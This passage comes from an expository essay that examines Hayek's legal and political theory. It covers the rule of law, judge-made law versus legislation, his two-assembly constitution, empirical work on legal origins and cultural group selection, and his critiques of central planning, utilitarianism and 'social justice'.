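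The two tests work better together than alone, but each covers less than Hayek hoped. Generality restrains lawmakers when the rule will also burden them and their friends. A majority that already attends one church loses nothing by making attendance compulsory, so generality does not restrain it. The other test would forbid the law, but someone has to apply that test, so the lawmaker ends up with the discretion that Hayek wanted to take from the official.

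By 1973 Hayek had a further answer to the problem that a general rule can be tyrannical. He argued that compulsory worship could not be a rule of just conduct, because failing to worship is not an action towards others. He made an exception for societies that believe a supernatural power may punish the whole group for one person's sins. Lemieux (2022), in *F.A. Hayek*, finds the exception worrying and concludes that Hayek never solved the problem. The exception does expose the difficulty, because almost any private act can count as an action towards others if enough people believe that it harms them. The restriction to actions towards others therefore depends on a view of what counts as harm, which the formal attributes of rules do not supply.

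Conscription also has a different status in Hayek's later theory. An order to join the army assigns a task within an organisation, so it is not a rule of just conduct. He could defend it only as an exception for emergencies.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz made a related point in a 1977 essay about the rule of law, the ideal that governments should act through known and settled rules. Lawyers usually take this ideal to require that laws be general, public, clear, stable and laid down in advance. Raz argued that a regime could in principle meet these requirements better than the Western democracies while denying human rights and segregating people by race. He compared the rule of law to the sharpness of a knife, which makes the knife work better whatever it is used for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* reports that he therefore insisted on keeping the ideal separate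 from democracy, human rights and social justice.

The American legal theorist Lon Fuller thought the separation was too sharp, because even the worst regimes hesitate to write their cruelties into public law. But the slave codes of the American South and the statutes of apartheid South Africa suggest that regimes can hesitate very little.

Hayek has a better reply in his requirement that the same rules apply to everyone, which apartheid violated. Yet in a passage that Lemieux quotes, Hayek allowed rules that are the same only for "whole classes of members not individually designated by name", and a law for one race fits that wording. In his system, such a law is wrong because it denies most people a protected domain equal to that of others. That is a good reason, but it is a demand about the law's content, and Raz could fairly say that people should argue for it openly as a matter of justice.

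### Which expectations a judge protects

In 1410 two masters of the grammar school at Gloucester sued a rival for opening a school in the same town. The competition had forced them to cut their fee for each pupil from forty pence or two shillings a quarter to twelve pence. The court held that they had suffered a loss but no legal wrong.

In Hayek's account, a judge's task is to protect legitimate expectations, meaning those on which people's actions in their society have generally rested. She has to let other expectations be disappointed. For example, anyone may open a shop knowing that it will ruin the one across the street, and customers may leave a baker who was counting on them.

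Hayek gave two reasons why the law should not try to protect every expectation. People's expectations conflict, so no rule could satisfy them all. More importantly, most plans succeed only because other people keep changing theirs. Suppose the law required everyone to go on doing whatever others had come to expect. If a tin mine failed, leaving merchants with 200 kg for three firms that expected 300 kg, at least one firm would be unable to fill its orders, and its customers would then be unable to fill theirs. If a can maker may instead switch to a substitute, the disappointment stops with the people who used to sell him tin. Similarly, a town can rely on finding bread every morning partly because bakeries have no guarantee of staying open. Hayek concluded that the law should aim to have as many expectations as possible fulfilled overall, which means systematically disappointing some of them.

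Usually the parties' rights are clear and nobody sues. The interesting cases are those in which both sides have acted in good faith and no rule settles the matter. An English court heard such a case, *Taylor v Caldwell*, in 1863. A concert promoter had hired a music hall, which burned down before the first concert through nobody's fault, and the contract did not mention fire. Mr Justice Blackburn reasoned that both parties had taken the hall's existence for granted, so the owner did not have to pay for failing to provide it. In Hayek's terms, the judge put into words a rule that people had already been following in practice, and the test of such a rule is whether they recognise it when they hear it.

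Hayek compared the judge's work to a scientist's. The judge may reach her answer by intuition, but she has to defend it against every objection and fit it to the existing rules. Hayek thought that most cases have only one right solution, which seems too strong. Blackburn could have put the loss on the owner, who was better placed to insure the building, and promoters and owners could have planned around that rule just as well. If the aim is only for people to know what to expect, any settled rule will often do, and the judge needs another reason to choose one.

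Hayek's account is also circular. Judges protect expectations that are legitimate because they match established practice, which earlier judgments have helped to shape. Hayek described this circularity himself, observing that every new rule creates new expectations. It does little harm if the original practices were fair, but if they were unfair, a judge who faithfully protects expectations will protect the unfairness too.

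Hayek came to think that a judge guided by shared ideas of justice may be more predictable than one restricted to written rules. By the time of the trilogy, this belief had helped turn him towards the common law, the English law that judges built up case by case. He wrote that some thirty years in common-law countries had not persuaded him, and that he began to doubt written codes only when he went back to live under one. He argued that the decisions that shock the public are usually those where a judge stuck to the letter of a statute. That may be so, but he offered no count of cases, and his argument assumes that judges and litigants share an idea of what is fair.

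### Why grown law needs legislation

Hayek saw a role for legislation in shaping the law, though readers sometimes take all this to mean that he wanted to leave it to judges. The chapter in which he praises customary law also explains why such law needs correction by legislation, which he called possibly the only practicable way out when it goes wrong. Thomas, in *Law and Order*, describes Hayek as treating customary law and legislation as interdependent, and Lemieux thinks this view makes him less conservative than he first appears.

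Hayek gave several reasons why case law sometimes needs to be corrected by legislation. Case law is "a sort of one-way street" because judges who have gone some distance in one direction often cannot turn back, even when they see that the earlier decisions had bad results. It also develops slowly, because judges have to wait for suitable disputes, and a new technology may need rules sooner.

A judge who wants to abandon a bad rule faces a problem of fairness, because the parties relied on that rule when they acted. If she changes it in deciding their case, she punishes one of them for trusting the law. A parliament can announce a new rule months before it takes effect, which gives everyone time to adapt. This is Hayek's best argument for legislation, because it follows directly from his idea that law exists to guide expectations.

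Hayek thought the most frequent cause of trouble was that the judges had come from one class. He named the law between master and servant, landlord and tenant, creditor and debtor, and business and customer, and observed that in the first two, one side had supplied almost all the judges. In English law on workplace injuries, for example, judges developed a doctrine from 1837 that a worker hurt by a colleague's carelessness could not claim against their common employer, on the theory that he had accepted the risk when he took the job. Parliament limited the doctrine in 1880 and abolished it only in 1948. Hayek wanted the law to treat both parties by the same principles, whoever gained as a result, rather than lean towards workers.

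Hayek concedes more than his tone suggests when he accepts that class bias in the law may need correcting. If judges could get whole branches of the law wrong for a century, a rule's origin in lawsuits is weak evidence that it is fair. The main problem is then how to tell good inherited rules from bad ones, which the next section discusses.

Legislatures also created much private law deliberately. English statutes introduced copyright in 1710 and general limited liability for companies in 1855. The 1855 statute deliberately and suddenly changed what creditors could expect. France codified its private law in 1804 and Germany in 1900. Hayek replied that codes have only put existing law in order, and that nobody has designed a whole legal system.

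This is largely right about the French and German codes, which drew heavily on Roman law and local custom. Hayek also held that classical Roman law had itself grown through the opinions of legal scholars, so a civil code can contain grown law. Turkey is a harder case, because in 1926 it replaced its family law and much of its other private law with an almost complete copy of the Swiss civil code. That code had grown out of Swiss practice, so the Turkish example does not refute the claim about design. But it shows that a government can impose rules of just conduct that its people had never followed, which fits badly with the picture of law as custom put into words. The claim about form still holds. Copyright, limited liability and the Swiss code are all general rules for unknown people, and Hayek could accept every one of them as *nomos* whatever their origin.

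### A constitution with two assemblies

Hayek's main objection to legislation was that the same assembly makes the general rules and directs the government. He traced this to the origins of parliaments, which grew up to grant or refuse consent to the king's taxes. They dealt with government business from the start, and acquired the power to change the rules of just conduct only later, because they already existed. Anything they passed then counted as law, including orders to particular people. Hayek thought that such an assembly cannot refuse responsibility for anything. Because it has the power to remove any single grievance, people assume it could remove all of them, although removing one usually creates another.

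Limiting parliament to making general rules, the obvious remedy, would leave the executive uncontrolled if parliament also gave up finance and criticism of the administration. Hayek quoted a remark attributed to Napoleon, who professed great respect for a legislature limited in this way, which would have left him free of control. Ancient Athens came closer to a solution, because its ordinary assembly could not change the basic laws by decree and a specially elected body had to take part in changing them.

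In the last volume of the trilogy Hayek proposed two elected assemblies with different jobs:

- The Legislative Assembly would make and revise the rules of just conduct. Its members would be between 45 and 60 years old and would serve for fifteen years, with one-fifteenth of them replaced each year. People would vote for it once in their lives, in the year they turned 45, and would choose from among their own age group. Members could not stand again.
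- The Governmental Assembly would resemble an existing parliament, with parties and regular elections. It would run public services and decide how much to spend, but it could not give orders to private citizens except under rules that the Legislative Assembly had made.

A constitutional court would decide disputes over which assembly, if either, had a given power. The Governmental Assembly would set the total amount of tax and the Legislative Assembly would set the rule for dividing it among taxpayers, so that a majority could not vote for spending and make others pay for it. The limits on coercion would apply except in defined emergencies.

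The division is easiest to see in what Hayek called social legislation. The Legislative Assembly would be responsible for abolishing a legal privilege of employers. The Governmental Assembly would be responsible for paying for the care of people who cannot provide for themselves, using taxes raised on a uniform principle. Neither could pass a law meant to raise the incomes of small farmers by directing what others may buy or charge.

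The long terms and single election are meant to free the lawmakers from parties and from the need to win votes with favours, and they probably would. But members chosen for their standing among 45-year-olds might share the outlook of one class, as Hayek said the old judges sometimes did. He also thought it hardly reasonable that civil servants, pensioners and the unemployed should vote on what the rest must pay them. Excluding them would have denied many people a vote for the Governmental Assembly.

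The court would have the hardest task. It would have to decide whether a rent ceiling aims at a result for a particular group, even though its supporters will call it a rule against exploitation. Hayek accepted that no text could settle such questions alone. He held that all power rests on opinion, and that a legislature is limited only as long as people refuse to treat its particular commands as law.

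### The evidence from common-law countries

If judge-made law protects people's plans better than legislation, countries that rely on it might be expected to prosper. Hamowy (2003), in *F. A. Hayek and the Common Law*, counts the claim that common law is better for a free society among Hayek's most significant ideas about legal history. Mahoney (2001), in *The Common Law and Economic Growth*, tested a version of this claim by comparing economic growth between 1960 and 1992 in countries whose law derives from English common law and in civil-law countries, whose law derives from the codes of continental Europe. The common-law countries grew faster. Over 32 years, an extra half a percentage point of growth a year would make a country about 17 per cent richer.

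Differences in growth between countries with different legal systems may not be caused by the law, because rich or well-governed countries might have picked one kind of law. Economists can get round this problem because most countries received their legal system from a conqueror or coloniser long before 1960. Mahoney used this to estimate how much of the difference in growth came from the law, and his results suggest that common law raises growth by making property and contracts more secure. Earlier studies had found that common-law countries have larger financial markets, but Mahoney thought limited government, which was Hayek's explanation, mattered more.

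The weak point is that Britain brought its colonies schools, trade and a way of governing as well as courts, and any of these might explain the growth. Daniel Klerman, Mahoney and two colleagues took up this problem in "Legal Origin or Colonial History?" (2011), using places where the coloniser and the legal system do not match. Britain, for instance, ruled Mauritius for more than a century and a half but left most of its French private law in place. They found strong evidence that colonial history apart from the law explains the differences in growth, while the results for other outcomes were mixed. This deserves a good deal of weight because Mahoney had made the original case.

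The research on finance has had similar trouble. In 2010 Holger Spamann, one of Mahoney's co-authors, rechecked the index of shareholders' rights behind many of these studies and corrected the scores of 33 of the 46 countries. The corrected index no longer showed that common-law countries protect shareholders better. Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales found in 2003 that the French stock market in 1913 was about twice as large as the American one relative to national income. Legal tradition has difficulty explaining this, because the two countries' traditions already differed long before then.

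The choice of legal system may also depend on a country's judges. Arruñada and Andonova (2008) argue that common-law countries could leave judges more discretion because judges there did not threaten the growth of a market economy. On that view, a written code may protect markets better where judges are hostile to them, and countries that have recently built market economies have mostly done so by statute.

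Economists still find that legal tradition is correlated with many differences in regulation and finance, but they disagree about why. The evidence that common law causes differences in growth looks weak. Even a stronger result would have been only indirect evidence for Hayek. Comparing legal families does not compare *nomos* with *thesis*, because by 1960 every common-law country had many statutes, and the French law of contract consists mostly of what he would call rules of just conduct. A closer test would compare, within a single country, fields of law that judges developed with fields that parliament wrote, or follow one field before and after a statute replaced the case law.

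## How social rules evolve and how they can be improved

Since judges could leave an unfair rule in place for a century, Hayek needed a further reason to trust inherited rules, and he found it in a theory of cultural evolution. He argued that groups live by different rules and those with better rules do better, so inherited rules have survived a selection process that nobody designed. He sketched the theory in "Notes on the Evolution of Systems of Rules of Conduct" (1967) and developed it in the epilogue to *Law, Legislation and Liberty*.

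### How a breach becomes a tradition

Hayek started from rules that people follow without being able to state them. A child of five can form the plural of a word she has never heard, though she could not explain how. Hayek thought we learn much of our sense of fairness in the same way, by copying the people around us. Such a rule exists in us as a readiness to act, or to take offence, in a certain kind of situation.

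The rules that individuals follow are distinct from the order those rules produce. In the 1967 essay, Hayek mentioned the arrow formation of migrating geese. Presumably no goose has the arrow in mind, and it forms because each goose responds to the birds near it. If the birds in one flock responded a little differently, the flock might straggle and tire, and fewer would arrive. Success depends on the formation, but the survivors pass on their way of responding. According to the legal philosopher Gerald Postema's reconstruction of the theory in *Nature as First Custom*, human groups likewise compete through the order their rules produce, and the rules last or vanish with the group's success.

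New rules begin when somebody breaks an old one. Hayek claimed that barter with outsiders, private property in land, competition with fellow craftsmen, variable prices and lending at interest all began as violations of custom. Suppose the shoemakers of a town have always charged the same price, and one of them starts to charge less, only to get more customers. The other shoemakers are furious, but a few copy him and shoes get cheaper. If enough changes of this kind make the town prosper, outsiders move there and adopt its customs, and other towns imitate it, without anybody needing to know which customs made it rich.

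Hayek thought groups with good rules had grown mainly by attracting outsiders, and less by having more children. But he also thought groups that learned the restraints of a larger society had probably killed off those that never did.

Hayek used his theory of how rules evolve to explain why people dislike the rules of the market. By his estimate, our ancestors spent some 50,000 generations in bands of fifteen to forty people who shared food roughly according to need, and at most 500 generations in anything like modern conditions. A farmer who sells his grain to strangers while a neighbour goes short offends feelings that suited life in the band. Hayek concluded that the demand for a just distribution of income is a relapse into the band's morals. Even if he was right about its origin, the demand could still be justified, since people can hold a correct belief for primitive reasons. The evidence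 for his account is also thin. He called it conjectural history and admitted that we know almost nothing about how the rules of early groups changed.

### When breaking the rule pays

In *Spontaneous Market Order and Social Rules* (1986), the German economist Viktor Vanberg pointed out that Hayek moved between two explanations of why a practice spreads. The cheap shoemaker's practice spreads because it benefits each person who adopts it. Other practices are supposed to spread because they help the group. The two explanations conflict when a rule benefits the group but burdens the person who follows it.

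Suppose a town has 100 traders, and keeping promises even when it hurts costs each honest trader 2 a month. Each honest trader also creates trust worth 5 a month to the town, shared equally among all 100. If everybody is honest, each trader is 3 better off than in a town where nobody is. But a single cheat among 99 honest traders gets 4.95, because he shares in the trust without the cost of being honest. Although honest towns do better than dishonest ones, cheats do better than honest traders within any town, so honesty dies out if traders copy whoever is doing best near them.

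Competition between towns can outweigh this only if towns differ enough. Let *F* be the share of all the variation in honesty that lies between towns. It is 0 if every town has the same mix of honest traders and cheats, and 1 if some towns are entirely honest and the rest are entirely cheats. In a simple model, *F* is also the difference between the average share of honest neighbours that an honest trader has and the share that a cheat has. An honest trader therefore expects to gain 5*F* more from his neighbours than a cheat does, but gives up 2 more. Honesty spreads if 5*F* is greater than 2, so more than 40 per cent of the variation must lie between towns.

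Hayek gave two reasons why people follow rules when they could gain by cheating. The first was enforcement. If the town fines a cheat 3, he is left with 1.95 and would have done better by being honest. Enforcement also takes time and trouble, so each trader would rather leave it to the others, but it is usually a smaller burden than honesty, since few people cheat once they know about the fines. The second was that people are rule-following animals who need rules to make sense of what others do, and they are not constantly looking for the best moment to cheat. That is surely true of many people much of the time, but a town where one trader in ten was an exception would still need the fines.

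Imitation raises a separate difficulty, which Postema thinks is more serious. Suppose a merchant takes back a cracked pot although custom lets him refuse. An onlooker might conclude that merchants should take back cracked pots, or that they should oblige regular customers, or that they should give way to powerful men. Unless most onlookers settle on the same rule, no new custom forms. Hayek's solution was that chiefs and judges put the rule into words. But a chief who does this is deliberately looking after the whole group's rules, so Postema concludes that the evolution of rules has had deliberate help from the beginning. This seems right, and it weakens the contrast between grown rules and made ones.

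### What fieldwork has measured

Hayek gave no figures for how much groups' rules differ, but anthropologists have since measured this. In *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, Handley and Mathew (2020) asked 759 people from four herding peoples of northern Kenya, the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana, whether they agreed with 49 statements about how one should behave. For each pair of groups, they calculated what share of the variation in answers lay between the groups rather than within them. If 70 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of another group of the same size agree with a statement, the share is 16 per cent.

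The last column below applies the rule from the honest town, that the benefit to the group times *F* must exceed the cost to the individual.

| Groups compared | Variation between groups (*F*) | Benefit needed, as a multiple of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Norms, between clans or territorial sections of one people | 0.2 to 5.8% | 17 to 500 |
| Norms, between the four peoples | 8.7 to 21.5% | about 5 to 11 |
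| Genes, between 27 neighbouring peoples in the Congo | at most 0.2% | at least 500 |

Competition between groups could thus favour a costly custom where it could hardly ever favour a costly gene, because newcomers bring their genes with them but often adopt local customs. Still, the benefit of promise-keeping in the example is only 2.5 times its cost, so it would not spread in any of these settings without enforcement.

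Handley and Mathew also described 16 situations in which somebody could help or harm a stranger, and varied whether the stranger came from the same clan, another clan or another people. Approval of the cooperative choice fell as cultural difference rose. When the between-group share of cultural variation went from 5 to 15 per cent, the predicted chance that a person would approve nearly halved. Differences in norms about cattle raiding mattered most. The Turkana punish men who show cowardice on a raid. Their norms forbid raiding nearly a million other Turkana but encourage raids on other peoples. One would expect this pattern if whole peoples compete with one another.

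Handley and Mathew's data cover what people called right, not what they did. The data were also collected at one time, so they do not show any rule spreading. Cultural difference is closely correlated with geographic distance (0.93), although distance had no clear effect of its own in their model. The Rendille were an exception, approving of helping the Samburu more often than of helping another Rendille clan. They are few and depend on their stronger neighbours, and Handley and Mathew suggest that Rendille elders may have reached this norm through discussion.

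Speed is a further problem for Hayek. In 1995 Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson estimated from New Guinea records that about 2 to 31 per cent of groups die out each generation. At those rates a single useful custom would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread. Group extinction is therefore much too slow to have produced modern commercial law, so Hayek has to rely on migration and imitation. Some evidence suggests that competition works faster in a modern economy. Patrick Francois and two colleagues found in 2018 that stronger competition between firms made people within them more cooperative.

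Researchers still disagree about how much this kind of selection explains. Daniel Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, accepts that cultural groups compete but finds that people judge their group's norms and reshape them to suit themselves, rather than simply adopting them. If so, the unconscious copying that Hayek described is only part of the process, and a rule may have lasted because it suits the people with the most influence over it.

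### Survival and merit

Hayek's phrase "survival of the successful" is circular if "successful" just means "surviving". Vanberg (1994), in *Hayek's Legacy and the Future of Liberal Thought*, compares competing rules to tennis players. We can predict what sort of player will win a tennis tournament because we know the rules, but we could not predict what sort would win a contest whose rules we did not know. Competition between shops tends to favour good shops because the law stops shopkeepers from burning down each other's shops. A claim that cultural evolution favours good rules must also specify the conditions under which rules compete, which Hayek never did.

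Without such conditions, a rule can spread because its followers are better at killing. In the part of Turkana country where the team measured mortality, cattle raids cause half of all deaths among adult men. A norm of brave raiding may well help a people take pasture from its neighbours, but all of them would be better off if every people dropped it. The spread of European legal systems by conquest is likewise better evidence of the strength of European ships and guns than of the merits of European contract law. Perote-Peña (2025), in *F. A. Hayek's Thinking in the Light of Evolutionary Science*, thinks recent research largely vindicates Hayek, but warns that others now use the theory of group selection to argue for remaking individuals in the interests of the group.

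Peaceful imitation does not guarantee good results either. *The Evolution of the Market*, an essay published by Libertarianism.org, describes two groups, one that lives by trade and another that farms and fishes for its own use. A few of the fishermen start to trade and do well, so others copy them. The new rules spread because they benefit each person who adopts them, and they would spread even if the extra fishing wiped out the fish.

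Some harmful customs last because anyone who abandons them alone is worse off. Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for roughly a thousand years. The political scientist Gerry Mackie argued in 1996 that each family did so because an unbound girl could not marry well. The custom collapsed within about a generation after reformers founded societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. Its long survival was not evidence in its favour, and people who understood how it worked ended it deliberately.

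Hayek knew that a tradition's survival proves little about its worth. In *The Fatal Conceit* he wrote that he did not claim moral value for inherited traditions any more than for cockroaches, which have also survived a long time. He was unsure whether the rules that had increased the human population had made individuals happier. Yet he also wrote as if evolved rules deserved a deference that designed ones do not. Gray discusses the common charge that this makes the theory conservative rather than liberal, because it would justify whatever happened to last. Russian serfdom, for example, lasted for centuries.

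The American economist James Buchanan, who agreed with most of Hayek's economics, reviewed *The Fatal Conceit* in *Hayek and the Forces of History* (1988). He could not share Hayek's "faith in the beneficent working of the evolutionary process". Hayek had shown that good results can arise within a market without anyone intending them, but Buchanan thought Hayek was wrong to extend this to the laws that make a market possible. This objection is hard to answer because a bad law may go uncorrected for centuries, whereas prices correct a baker's mistakes within weeks.

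Hayek's argument survives as a reason for caution. A rule that has lasted through many changes of circumstance may do something useful that nobody has noticed, so a reformer should look for its function before abolishing it. This puts some burden of proof on the reformer, and the burden is heavier if the people living under the rule could have changed it if it harmed them.

### Criticising one rule at a time

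Hayek thought we could criticise any inherited rule, but not all of them at once. To judge one rule we have to take others for granted, because we rely on them to decide what the rule should achieve. He called this immanent criticism, meaning criticism from within a system of rules. He wrote that we can "tinker" with parts of the system but never redesign all of it.

The main question is whether the rule fits with the society's other rules. By this Hayek mainly meant that people who follow the rules can pursue their own plans without getting in each other's way, rather than that the rules are logically consistent. In one of his examples, custom lets farmers allow water to run off their land even when it damages the field below. This keeps upsetting the neighbours' plans, even though the society's other rules protect people's fields. If one farmer digs a ditch out of consideration, he upsets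 nobody's plans, and his practice may spread because it fits the other rules better than the old custom did.

Hayek's other test is whether we could make the rule universal. Following Immanuel Kant, he asked whether we can want everyone to live under the rule without giving up some other rule we are not prepared to sacrifice. He was not asking what would happen if everybody did the same thing, since a town where everybody baked bread would have no shoes. The test can show that a rule is unjust, but it cannot give us a complete set of just rules.

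Suppose a bakers' guild admits only its members' sons and has the right to close any other bakery. When a newcomer rents a house, builds an oven and sells bread to people who want it, the guild sues.

1. Hold the other rules fixed. People in this town may use their own property, make contracts and buy from whom they like.
2. Ask whose domain the newcomer has invaded. He has taken customers from the guild's members, but customers were never their property. The guild's rule stops him from using his own oven and stops his customers from choosing their baker, so it conflicts with the rest.
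3. Try to make the rule universal. If everyone already in a trade may shut others out, weavers and masons may do so too. The bakers' younger sons then have no trade to enter when the bakery goes to the eldest, and the guild pays more for its cloth and its ovens. The bakers want the privilege only for themselves.

The guild may reply that untrained bakers sell bad bread. That would support a different rule, under which anyone who passes a fair test of skill and cleanliness may open a bakery. In *The Constitution of Liberty* Hayek accepted such requirements if everybody who met them had a right to the permit. He thought competition required "no obstacles to the entry into each trade", and a test that a stranger can pass is a much smaller obstacle than a test of parentage.

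But the result depends on the first step. Suppose every trade in the town has a closed guild, sons are expected to follow their fathers into their trades, and most people approve. The bakers' rule then fits the system, and they can want it for everyone, while the newcomer conflicts with the system. By Hayek's account, craftsmen who competed with their fellows broke the rules of their day and helped to create the freedom he admired. Someone applying his tests at the time might have condemned the craftsmen he praises.

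Hayek knew that his method could not be used to judge between whole ways of life. He thought it would be wrong to revive an old Inuit man whose people had left him to die at the start of their winter journey, as their morals required and with his consent, unless one could take him into a society able to support him. He also defended the rules of an open society, which protect strangers and neighbours alike, only for people who already accept such a society as their aim. In a town of closed guilds, a critic would have to get that aim from outside the town's rules, perhaps from trade with other towns, religion or philosophy, and Hayek's method cannot be used to decide whether the critic is justified in adopting it.

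Postema finds a better account in the work of Hayek's friend, the philosopher Karl Popper. Hayek argued that we cannot examine all our rules at once, and he tended to treat this as a reason to leave most of them alone. Popper agreed that we always take something for granted, but held that we can make any particular assumption explicit and discuss it, then go on to the next. People can also argue about a proposal before anyone has to live under it, which in Popper's words lets our theories "die in our stead". This is much kinder than waiting for the group with the worse rule to fail, and *The Evolution of Order and the Role of the Individual* makes the same case against relying on what it calls the hard test of group selection.

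### Designing a constitution while distrusting design

In 1947 the English philosopher Michael Oakeshott wrote of Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom* that "a plan to resist all planning may be better than its opposite", but that such a plan belonged to the same style of politics. The remark became more apt thirty years later, when Hayek published a model constitution with two new assemblies. Barry says that Hayek proposed his radical reforms almost in defiance of his own belief in evolution.

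Hayek argued that a government, unlike a society, has to be designed. He also said that a country with a firmly established constitutional tradition should not replace its constitution with his model. He offered the model as "intellectual emergency equipment" for when existing institutions broke down, and as a guide for countries that had to write a constitution.

Vanberg offers a more general defence of designed rules. Engineers design cars, and the car market, which nobody designs, tests their designs against each other. Designed rules can compete in the same way, and Hayek's objection was to any one agency having the exclusive right to try things out. The comparison works well for company statutes or the bylaws of a housing association, which exist in many versions at once, but less well for a national constitution, because a country can have only one at a time and its citizens cannot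 easily try another.

Hayek did not contradict himself by proposing a new kind of legislature, but his warnings about complicated systems apply to it. No country had tried one like it, and he could not know how parties, newspapers and prospective candidates would adapt. His advice to tinker suggests changing a small part first, perhaps in one city, and watching what happens.

Buchanan wanted to judge rules by whether people would agree to them rather than by whether they had survived. People who are about to play cards can usually agree on the rules, because none of them knows what hand he will get. Buchanan, who developed the idea with Gordon Tullock in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), thought that citizens choosing general rules for a long period are in a similar position. They cannot tell whom a rule will favour in twenty years, so they have reason to choose one that is good for most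 people. On this view, a rule is good if everyone who lives under it would accept it, however old it is. Hayek came close to this when he called the best society the one we would choose if chance decided our place in it.

Agreement is difficult in the case of the guild because its members benefit from the existing rules and will veto open entry unless somebody pays them to accept it. Buchanan was willing to compensate them, and the French assembly that abolished the guilds in 1791 did promise to refund masters for the fees they had paid to join. Hayek would have asked whether the voters could foresee what a new rule would do, since people who agree to a rule expect to gain from it but may be wrong.

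The right method for a reform depends on whether one person can start it alone. A farmer can dig a ditch without anyone's consent, and his neighbours can see the result before they copy him. A Chinese family that stopped binding its daughters' feet on its own would only have spoiled the girls' chances of marriage, so families had to agree to stop together.

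## Planning without agreed ends

Chinese families could agree to end foot-binding because most of them wanted the same thing. Hayek thought a society run by a single economic plan would need agreement on almost everything and could never get it. This argument would hold even if the planner had all the facts.

Suppose a planner does know everything about the tin shortage, including that a kilogram is worth 4, 7 and 12 to the three firms. These figures reflect what the firms' customers will pay for canned food, radios and machines, which depends on how much money the customers have. If the planner also decides incomes, he cannot take the figures as given. A rise in pensions might increase the demand for canned food until tin is worth more to the can maker than to the solder maker. The planner has to decide how much pensioners' dinners matter compared with other people's radios, and more facts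 about tin cannot settle that question.

### A ranking that nobody has

In *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek argued that phrases like "the common good" cannot guide a plan, because they do not determine whether to build a clinic or a railway. A planner who directs all of a country's resources has to choose between all their competing uses, and so needs a ranking of every need of every person, which Hayek called a "complete ethical code". Ordinary morality forbids theft and fraud but does not settle whether ten more nurses matter more than a new bridge. Hayek added that moral codes had become less detailed over time, from the taboos that governed most of daily life in early societies to a few general limits on what people may do.

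Hayek did not assume that people are selfish. Someone who cares about everyone she knows still cares about only a tiny fraction of all human needs, so people's values are partial and often conflict. Hayek blamed this partly on the limits of imagination, but values would conflict even without those limits, because two people who know everything about a clinic and a railway can still disagree about which to build.

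A parliament may therefore vote for planning and then find no majority for any plan. If each of three members has a favourite plan but would rather have no plan than either of the others, all three want a plan, yet every plan loses two to one against having none. Hayek compared this to people committing to travel together before agreeing where to go. Voting on the plan clause by clause does not help, because its parts have to fit together. Parliament then hands the job to experts, whose own ranking of ends determines the plan. Hayek expected this to end in calls for an economic dictator.

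The argument is strongest against a plan that covers everything. In Lange's scheme, consumers would rank the goods in the shops by buying them, but the planning board would still have to decide how much the country invests, and so weigh people's present wants against their future ones. Hayek thought a state could also face this problem without controlling everything directly. He noted that German public authorities controlled the use of 53 per cent of national income in 1928, and argued that a state with so large a share indirectly controls almost all economic life. But French public spending has exceeded half of national output since the early 1990s, and people there still choose their jobs, their purchases and their governments. Much of the money goes on pensions and benefits, which people spend as they like, so the state does not have to rank what they buy.

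### Catallaxy

Hayek thought the word "economy" encouraged people to treat a country as if it had a single ranking of aims. A household or a firm is an economy in the strict sense, because someone divides its known resources among aims ranked by importance. A country contains millions of such economies, with no common ranking. He called the market order that connects them a catallaxy, from a Greek verb that meant "to exchange" and also "to change from enemy into friend".

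In a catallaxy people serve one another's ends without sharing them or even knowing what they are. A paper mill may supply a printer whose pamphlets the mill's owner would hate. The two need to agree only on the rules, such as who owns what and how it changes hands. Hayek counted this as a strength, because people who can cooperate only on a common purpose become enemies when their purposes differ.

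Like Buchanan, Hayek thought people can agree on rules partly because they cannot foresee whom the rules will benefit. In his example, mothers could never agree whose desperately ill child the doctor should see first, but before any child falls ill, they will readily agree that he should visit in whatever order makes him most efficient. Agreement would probably fail if the most efficient round always started in the same street, because mothers at the other end of town would have a reason to object.

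Without a common ranking of ends, there is no single measure of how well a catallaxy performs. Hayek claimed that competition pushes it towards a state in which nobody could produce more of one good without producing less of another. Many combinations of goods meet this condition. If a country could produce either 50 loaves and 10 coats or 20 loaves and 16 coats, only someone who ranks bread against coats can say which output is larger.

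Hayek acknowledged that the combination of goods a market produces depends on what people can afford. A market therefore weighs people's ends by how much money they can spend on them. Hayek defended the incomes as a by-product of the only known process that makes so much use of scattered knowledge. That is a reason to keep the process, but it does not show that the weights are right, and people who disagree about ends will still disagree about incomes.

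### Why Hayek rejected utilitarianism

Utilitarians seem to have the ranking of ends that Hayek thought was missing, because they judge everything by the happiness it produces. Hayek replied that they had overlooked why people have rules.

Hayek distinguished two versions of utilitarianism. Act utilitarians judge each action by its own effects. To do this properly, he argued, they would have to know all those effects, and people who knew them would not need rules. Rule utilitarians ask instead which kinds of action have the best effects when people generally perform them. But the usefulness of a rule depends on the other rules in force. Requiring sellers to disclose defects, for example, is much more useful where buyers cannot return goods. So a rule utilitarian can only judge particular rules while taking others as given, which Hayek called immanent criticism, and can never justify the whole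 system by its usefulness.

Hayek's objection that act utilitarianism requires complete knowledge is too strong. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian philosopher he quotes, asked people to compare the pleasures and pains "that can be foreseen as probable results", which requires only estimates. A utilitarian can also follow rules because his own estimates are unreliable, which is close to Hayek's reason for following them. Hayek's objection to rule utilitarianism is better, but it applies only to someone who wants to justify all the rules at once.

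Hayek was also inconsistent about when rules would be unnecessary. He wrote that people would not need them if they were omniscient and agreed on the importance of all their ends, but later in the same chapter he dropped the condition about agreement. The earlier statement is correct, because two farmers who know everything but want the same field still need a rule about who owns it. His argument about ends is therefore separate from his argument about knowledge.

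### The attack on "social justice"

Hayek had planned to show that people would never agree on what social justice requires. He then tried to make the best possible case for the idea and concluded that the term was "entirely empty and meaningless". He starts from the claim that only human conduct can be just or unjust. Market incomes result from the choices of millions of people, none of whom intended the overall pattern. If a man earns $200,000 a year selling matches to millions while another earns $20,000 by giving great wisdom to a few thousand, nobody has decided that the first deserves more.

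Incomes also show people where others want their work. If pay depended on merit, a skilled worker in a declining trade would have no reason to leave it, and an authority would have to tell people where to work. Hayek concluded that "social justice" makes sense only in an organisation such as an army, where a superior assigns both the tasks and the rewards.

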